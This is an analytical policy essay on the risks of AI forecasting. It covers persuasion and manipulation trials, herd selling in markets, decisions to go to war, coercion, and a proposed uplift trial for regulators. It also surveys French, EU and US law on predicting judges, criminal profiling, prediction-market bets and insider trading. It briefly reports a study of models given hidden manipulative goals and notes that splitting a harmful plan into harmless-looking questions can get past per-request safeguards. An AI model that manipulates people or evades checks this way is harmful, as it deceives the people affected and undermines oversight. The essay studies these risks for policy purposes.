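Several recent trials measure how well AI persuades people, but they don't separate forecasting from other skills. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI moved the ratings by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points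 more than professional canvassers did. In a test with real money, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, a conversation with AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

Speed and volume seem to explain much of the AI's advantage. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The coaching showed debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, but it didn't significantly improve their results. This is weak evidence that knowing what works on people isn't the main limit on persuasion in a conversation. However, no group received forecasts of how a listener would respond, and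 the AI may have been predicting its listeners' responses without stating them.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. Forecasting the best time to send a message could therefore matter as much as forecasting the best message, but the trials didn't test that either.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, America and India. Some participants discussed policy, finance or health with a model that had a hidden goal, while others read one-sided information cards. The results differed between topics and countries, so a trial about voting can't replace one about money. Using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make the model more successful, which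 is a good reason to measure the effects on people instead of counting the tactics. Google DeepMind could use trials like these for its own manipulation threshold, but a forecasting threshold would need another group of participants whose model also received forecasts.

One older experiment compared people with and without an AI forecaster. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, let people consult a GPT-4 chatbot while they predicted the results of a behavioural study, and their predictions improved. The participants had no decisions to make using their forecasts, so the experiment shows uplift in forecasting but not in what people can do with better forecasts.

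### Market abuse and destabilising trade

Most profitable trading on good forecasts is legitimate. Market manipulators usually need inside information, enough money to move the price, or an audience for a false rumour. A forecast can help them choose when to act but can't replace any of these, so forecasting ability is rarely the limiting factor.

Destabilising trade is different, because nobody has to intend it. Suppose 20 funds hold the same government's bonds, and each sells when it thinks the chance of default has passed 10%. If the funds make their own forecasts, they will sell on different days, and some won't sell at all. If all 20 buy forecasts from the same company, they may try to sell within the same minute, and the price could collapse. A shared forecast with an excellent Brier score could still cause more damage than 20 less accurate ones, because the damage comes from everyone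 selling at once.

According to Hürriyet Daily News, Toby Shevlane of Mantic thinks AI forecasting is probably already having a small impact on financial markets, because some customers use it when they trade. FutureSearch's portfolio and the fortune Theo Summer made on Kalshi are evidence about profit, but neither had a comparison group trading without the AI or shows what happened to other people in the market. A useful trial would run a simulated market of 20 traders several times, giving them no forecaster, different forecasters or the same forecaster, and record the largest price fall in each run. The threshold would be a price fall of a certain size rather than a certain profit.

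### Aggression and the opponent's response

A government that wants to attack a neighbour needs an army, supplies, some political support and a guess about how the neighbour and its allies will respond. Most governments and nearly all armed groups are limited mainly by a lack of force. Prediction is the main constraint for a country that is strong enough to win but hesitates because it doesn't know whether others will intervene.

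Better forecasts could make such a country more or less aggressive. Suppose its leaders will attack only if they think the chance of intervention is below 20%. Without a good forecaster, they put the chance at 30% in every crisis and never attack. With one, they learn that the chance is 5% in half of the crises and 55% in the other half, so they attack half the time. If their limit were 40% instead, they would attack every time without the forecaster and half the time with it. Because the same gain in accuracy can lead to more attacks or fewer, a trial should count how often people attack as well as how often they win.

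Wargames are the obvious place to do this. Forethought suggests, among other things, an AI simulator that plays many rounds of a wargame with existing rules. It also warns that, in simulated scenarios, any systematic bias in the AI "game master" that judges the results would affect everything that follows. A planner might win more often only because they had learned to predict the game master.

The Freeciv experiments involved simulated wars, but they measured how accurately models predicted changes in the game, not whether a player given the forecasts would attack more often or win more. Even an experiment that tested this would not show whether a forecaster could predict a real cabinet's secret discussions. To learn about those, a government would probably need spies more than a better model.

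### Control of individuals

An abusive partner or employer usually needs power over the victim, such as control of their home, money or job. They often know the victim well already, so a forecaster may not add much. A police state is a more worrying case. It has power over millions of people but can't watch them all, so a forecaster could provide information it lacks by predicting who will protest, inform on others or give in to threats.

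There is some evidence that AI can predict how individuals will respond. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes an earlier project that gave AI models a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 people. The models predicted each person's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the person repeated them two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, the models would therefore predict about 68% correctly. But answering a survey carries little risk, whereas a person who resists a threat may lose their job or go to prison, and nobody can ethically run a realistic trial of how people respond to such threats.

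*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) reviews weaker results. In one study, simulated customers expressed only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. A coercer who relied on such a model would underestimate how much people resist, which might make him less successful but not necessarily less harmful. In another study, a small model trained on records of shoppers' clicks predicted their next actions better than leading general models did. This suggests that access to private records can matter more than having the best AI when predicting what individuals will do. A threshold that covered only the most advanced models could therefore miss a security service that used a small model trained on the population's phone records.

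### A trial with matched teams

A regulator could test the election route with harmless questions and real people. For example, testers could recruit 98 teams with some campaign experience and sort them into 49 pairs with similar results in a practice round. Both teams in a pair would try to win support for the same made-up proposal, such as moving a town's market to Sundays. They would get the same budget, polling data and 50 messages, and a coin toss would decide which team also gets the forecaster. Each team would then choose five messages to show to its own randomly selected group of 400 volunteers.

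An AI writes all the messages beforehand, so no team benefits from a better writer. The teams without the forecaster can run a small pilot survey, because a real campaign could run one. The outcome is the percentage of volunteers who support the proposal.

The regulator should derive the trigger from the harm it wants to prevent. If a campaign can reach a quarter of voters just before an election, and the forecaster adds two points of support among them, the campaign gains half a point across the whole electorate. The other side loses the same half point, so the gap changes by one point. A regulator who wants to prevent a forecaster from overturning leads of up to one point would therefore worry about an uplift of two points among the voters reached.

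If the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of five points, the number of pairs needed is

((1.96 + 0.84) × 5 / 2)² = 49.

The standard error of the average difference is then 5 / √49, or about 0.7 points. The regulator could require safeguards if the teams with the forecaster do better by at least 1.4 points on average. A forecaster that adds nothing would reach that threshold by luck about one time in 40, and one that adds two points would reach it about 80% of the time. If the threshold were two points instead, half of the forecasters that add exactly two points would escape the safeguards.

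The testers should also let the AI choose the messages by itself. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners without it, but that the AI alone often did better than the beginners using it. If the same happened with forecasts, a trial of assisted teams would underestimate what a more skilful user could achieve.

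The main part of the trial needs 39,200 volunteers, and testing the AI's own choices needs another 19,600. Recruiting that many people seems feasible, since University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports a project with nearly 77,000. Reproducing what real manipulators do is harder, because they can lie and exploit people's fears more freely than researchers can. The trial would therefore measure how much the forecaster helps people choose between acceptable messages, and the regulator would have to guess how much more it would help with messages the researchers couldn't test.

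### When the danger is the gap

A regulator could also set a relative threshold, based on how much better one actor can forecast than everyone else. This is hard to measure when some forecasters are kept secret, but a regulator can at least compare a new model with the best one on the market.

To find out whether the gap is really the problem, testers can add rounds in which both sides have the forecaster. Suppose an attacker and a defender each win half of their contests without it:

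| | Attacker wins with no forecaster | Attacker wins when only he has it | Attacker wins when both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap causes the harm | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| The forecaster favours attackers | 50% | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, the remedy is wider access, such as releasing the model to everyone on the same day. Restricting it to a few approved customers, the usual safeguard, would make the harm worse. In the second row, wider access would only increase the number of successful attackers.

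Trading is probably closest to the first row. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving no profits for small investors who can't afford such tools. Cheap access would reduce the advantage of investors who can afford them. But if everyone used the same forecaster, they might all sell at once, so the regulator would want several competing forecasters instead of one good public one. Coercion is closer to the second row, since a landlord can still evict a tenant who has an excellent forecaster.

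Equal access for customers also leaves the supplier with an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of an argument use the same AI, the company that controls it could influence the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A forecasting company could do something similar by refusing certain questions or keeping its best forecasts for itself.

The gap may sometimes close on its own. The University of Oxford reports that, with extra training, very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as huge private ones. If the same is true of forecasting, a leading company's advantage won't last long. But Forethought's concern about richer users paying for more computing would remain.

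### Missing routes, divided questions and slow trials

Regulators can only list the routes to harm they have thought of. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The actual threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide. A list of four routes for forecasting could easily be wrong in the same way.

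The best reply is to keep checking who uses forecasters, for what, and how often, and to add routes as they appear. This should work reasonably well for harms that start small and happen repeatedly, such as investment fraud. It is much less reassuring for a coup, which may need to succeed only once, or for models that people run privately.

Splitting a harmful plan into innocent-looking questions could get it past a safeguard that checks requests one at a time. This is less of a problem for the threshold, because teams in the trial can ask the forecaster anything and combine the answers freely, and the measured uplift includes what they gain from doing so. If most of that uplift comes from asking many harmless questions, filtering requests won't help much, and the company should limit who can ask thousands of them.

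Trials with people are also slow. Hackenburg and colleagues' four studies ran from October 2025 to May 2026, much longer than a leading model typically stays ahead. Goldstein and Sastry warn that frequent testing of new models may become expensive.

Replacing the volunteers with AI models would save time but distort the results. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded 93.7% of simulated voters but only 63.1% of human ones. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) reproduced a real experiment's finding that social messages increase turnout and purely informational ones don't, but exaggerated the effects. Simulations could therefore help identify which forecasters need a trial with human volunteers, but they couldn't show whether the uplift was above or below two points.

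A better way to save time is to reuse the messages. Testers can measure the effect of all 50 messages on real people once, then ask each new forecaster to choose five and look up how well those five did. This takes minutes and needs no new volunteers. The testers would have to keep the messages and results secret so that no model learns them in training, and replace them every year or two as public opinion changes. They would still need teams of people to measure how much the forecasts help a human campaigner, but only when a new model's choices did much better than the last model's.

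## How laws limit prediction by subject, use and access

Some laws protect particular people from predictions about them, others stop people from betting on a forecast or publishing it, and insider-trading law punishes people who profit from information they had no right to use. These laws apply to an AI forecaster whatever its Brier score. No law in France, the European Union or the United States appears to restrict a forecast because it is accurate.

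### Judges and suspects

A French law of 2016 opened up court decisions as public data, which let software developers study how individual judges rule. IERDJ (2022), a French institute for legal research, quotes a definition of "predictive justice" as identifying what judge Y will decide in dispute X. Article 33 of the 2019 justice reform banned predictions about individual judges. The text tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to "evaluate, analyse, compare or predict" their real or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

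Lawmakers feared that people would score judges, shop around for a favourable one or campaign against those they disliked. pommedeterresautee, in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, writes that these fears grew partly out of SupraLegem, a website that analysed French court decisions. The writer, who worked on the site, had told officials that judges' names added nothing to such analysis but made misuse easier. Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), in *Amendement No CL721*, objected to hiding the names because court hearings are public and no other European country hid the names of its judges. They proposed leaving the names visible but banning their reuse, which is roughly what the law now does.

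The ban has no exception for research or for correct predictions. But it covers only identity data, so a program may still estimate how a typical French court would decide a dispute with given facts.

The EU's AI Act bans some AI predictions that a person will commit a crime. The ban, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 5.1(d)*, covers risk assessments "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. The European Commission's *Recital 42* bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on their nationality, debts or type of car.

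The EU AI Act's ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban doesn't cover all crime forecasting, so police can generally still predict which streets will have burglaries. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that a system is illegal only if it meets every condition of the ban, although most systems that fall under an exception count as high-risk and carry other duties. Because of the word "solely", a police force might avoid the ban by adding a few verifiable facts to a profile.

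Accuracy matters to the reason for only one of the two laws. More accurate predictions of how a French judge will rule make it easier to choose a court by its judge, so the harm grows with accuracy even though the law doesn't measure accuracy. The other law rests on the presumption of innocence, which applies however accurate the prediction is, because a man correctly given a 70% chance of committing a burglary still hasn't committed one.

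### Betting on war

In 2010, Congress let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) block some event contracts, the bets that people trade on prediction markets. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* quotes the "special rule" in the Commodity Exchange Act that grants this power. The CFTC can block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, a crime or something similar if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest.

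The regulation that the CFTC adopted in 2011 went further. It flatly bans exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" the named subjects, according to eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The law firm Cahill points out that the CFTC didn't define those subjects, so nearly every attempt to apply the ban caused a dispute.

The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved a replacement for the flat ban on 4 December 2026. The ban remains in force until the new rule takes effect, 60 days after its official publication. In its June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC planned to judge contracts case by case, weighing the useful information they provide against the risk of manipulation or insider trading.

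Under the proposal, whether a contract involves war or assassination depends on the event that settles it. A contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but one on how much oil passes through the strait doesn't. A contract on whether Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date involves assassination, because killing him would settle it. The exchange could avoid this by counting only peaceful exits, such as resignation or an election defeat.

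The CFTC considers election contracts to be outside the special rule, according to the Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*, although consumer advocates say these contracts endanger the integrity of the vote. The main court battles are over sports contracts, which several states regard as illegal gambling. The Block reports that a federal appeals court has sided with Nevada. The Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

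None of these rules restricts forecasting itself. An AI company can sell a forecast that China will attack Taiwan, and the buyer can use it to trade oil or shares.

### Objections to betting and objections to knowing

Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the special rule, wanted to stop people from profiting from "devastating events". Holman, in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, worries that officials will bet on inside information and that other people will manipulate events to win their bets. These objections to betting don't apply to a forecaster who has nothing at stake.

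Objections to people knowing a forecast would remain even if nobody could bet on it. For example, a public forecast that commandos will raid a compound this week could warn the people inside. Objections to betting and to knowing can overlap, because bets reveal what people know. The CFTC's proposal therefore counts the risk of leaking information against a contract.

The Policy Analysis Market shows how strong the objection to betting can be. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned it as a market where traders would forecast political, economic and military events in the Middle East. In July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan drew attention to example events on the project's website, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. They objected that people would profit from terrorism and murder. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day because of the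 outcry, before trading had begun and although no court had found it illegal.

Eight years later, the tournaments that produced the superforecasters also included questions about wars and political crises, and no comparable scandal followed. The tournaments didn't pay anyone for a death, which suggests that the senators objected mostly to the betting. The comparison is imperfect because the tournaments also attracted much less attention and their questions were usually less gruesome.

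Opinion poll laws restrict publication rather than betting. France bans publishing election polls on the day of the vote and the day before, and Italy bans it for the last 15 days. These bans aim to protect voters from late influence, but parties and banks can still commission private polls. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that hedge funds had bought private exit polls on the day of the Brexit referendum, when British broadcasters couldn't publish such results until voting ended. Such a ban can therefore leave the public knowing less than a few rich clients. The French ban may also not cover AI forecasts, because French law defines a poll as a survey that questions a sample of people, and a model can forecast an election without questioning anyone.

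### Trading on government secrets

In January 2026 an anonymous trader's winnings from bets on Maduro's fall raised suspicions of insider trading. In April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier, over what appear to be the same bets. They allege that he helped plan the operation to capture Maduro and used what he knew to place about 13 bets on Polymarket. CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket* reports that he staked roughly $33,000 and made a profit of about $410,000.

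The case is the first American prosecution for insider trading on a prediction market. On 26 October a federal court refused to dismiss it, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). The ruling applies the misappropriation theory, under which a person commits fraud by trading on information given to them in confidence. Prosecutors argue that Van Dyke's duty of confidence came from a nondisclosure agreement he had signed. He is also charged under provisions that protect government information, known as the "Eddie Murphy Rule" after the actor's character in *Trading Places*, who profits from a stolen crop report. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal Enforcement Priorities Signal Risk To Prediction Market Users* reports that the CFTC had never used these provisions before.

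The court also decided that military secrets can be property under wire fraud law, because most of an operational plan's value to the government comes from its confidentiality. It left for trial whether the bets were "swaps", a kind of financial contract. If they weren't, the charges under the Commodity Exchange Act might fail.

Van Dyke got back about $13 for every dollar he allegedly staked, so other traders must have thought these events unlikely. A civilian who estimated from the news that the events had a 30% chance would also have had good reason to buy the contracts. If the civilian had won the same amount, he would have had the same advantage over the people on the other side of the bets, but he wouldn't have broken any promise.

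### When an AI works out the secret

Suppose an AI system reads flight records, ship positions and warnings to pilots, and correctly gives a secret raid a 70% chance of happening within a week. It has worked out from public sources what only insiders were supposed to know. Insider-trading law would probably treat the people who might bet on the raid like this:

| Who bets | Does insider-trading law apply? |
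|---|---|
| A soldier who planned the raid | Yes, if the courts accept the theory in Van Dyke's case |
| A friend he tips off, who knows he is breaking a promise | Probably |
| A customer of an AI system that used only public sources | Probably not |
| A customer whose AI noticed unusual bets on the raid and copied them | Probably not |
| An AI company that used a soldier's confidential messages to its chatbot | Probably |
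| An employee who secretly uses her company's unreleased forecaster | Possibly |

The customer who relies on public sources has a strong defence. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that everyone with an information advantage must disclose it or refrain from trading. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation similarly states that research based on public data is not in itself inside information. But if the market routinely waits for an institution's forecasts, an unpublished one may count as inside information because its release could move prices. An AI forecaster with a large following could therefore fall under the rule even if it was less accurate than a little-known rival.

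The employee could be breaking the law by betting on the forecast for herself, because it may belong to her employer. The company could legally make the same bet if its system used only public data, even though the forecast would be no more accurate.

American law restricts some knowledge regardless of its source. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret even if it did not come from the government. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had relied largely on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A law can therefore cover inferences from public information, but this one did so by naming a dangerous subject, and it was hard to enforce once other people could make the same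 inferences.

### How well the rules work

The CFTC has applied the special rule only twice, both times to contracts on elections. A court rejected the agency's second decision, and *CFTC “Special Rule” Interpretation Led to an October Surprise* (Ward, 2024) describes how an appeals court then let Kalshi list the contracts. The CFTC now considers its reasoning in both cases wrong. The flat ban may have discouraged American exchanges from listing bets on war, but people could still reach foreign exchanges. Mondaq's *Classified Intel, Crypto And A Special Forces Sergeant* reports that Van Dyke allegedly failed to open an account at a regulated exchange, then used software that hid his location to trade on an overseas market.

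The French and EU bans have led to no widely known convictions or fines. Companies may be obeying them, or private predictions may be hard to detect. For example, a lawyer in Paris could secretly ask a chatbot how a particular judge is likely to rule.

Enforcement against insiders is more visible. CryptoPotato reports that Kalshi suspended three political candidates who had bet on their own races. Two of them accepted fines and five-year bans for trades worth less than $100. In September 2026, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over bets on audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

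Better AI forecasts could make insiders harder to find, because exchanges treat surprising accuracy as a clue to insider trading. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) describes such a review in October. Suppose an exchange with 10,000 accounts investigates everyone who wins a certain kind of long-shot bet. Ten accounts belong to insiders, who always win, and 0.5% of the others win by luck. The exchange will investigate about 60 accounts, of which one in six belongs to an insider. If AI forecasters raise the success rate of 1,000 honest traders to 10%, it will investigate about 155 accounts, and only one in 16 will belong to an insider. An insider could also claim that an AI gave him the idea, although an honest trader could support the same claim with a saved record of the forecast and its sources.

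### Is there a gap?

Existing laws are probably enough for trading. Markets depend on people who look for information that others have missed, and fraud and manipulation remain illegal however good the forecaster is. Bribery and blackmail are also already crimes, even when someone uses an AI to plan them. Lawmakers can protect another subject from prediction when a specific problem appears, as France did three years after it opened its court data.

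The laws are much weaker at protecting secrets whose exposure would put lives at risk. A military plan that depends on secrecy loses its value whether a soldier sells the date or an enemy's AI infers it from tanker flights. Insider-trading law protects such secrets only by punishing people who misuse information entrusted to them. This worked better when few outsiders could make such inferences. As AI makes them easier, more secrets can get out without anyone breaking a promise.

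A ban on these inferences would do little to stop foreign enemies, who would ignore it, and it could keep journalists from reporting that a war was coming. Governments could instead hide more of the clues, for example by restricting public flight data before an operation. That would help conceal raids, but it would not help against a private plot targeting officials, whose careers and public statements are easy to find.

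Timing is also a problem, because prosecutors can only punish people who use forecasts to plan a coup if the coup fails. None of these laws requires a developer to test a general-purpose forecaster for dangerous uses before selling it, and signatories to the EU Code of Practice commit only to considering forecasting as a possible source of risk.
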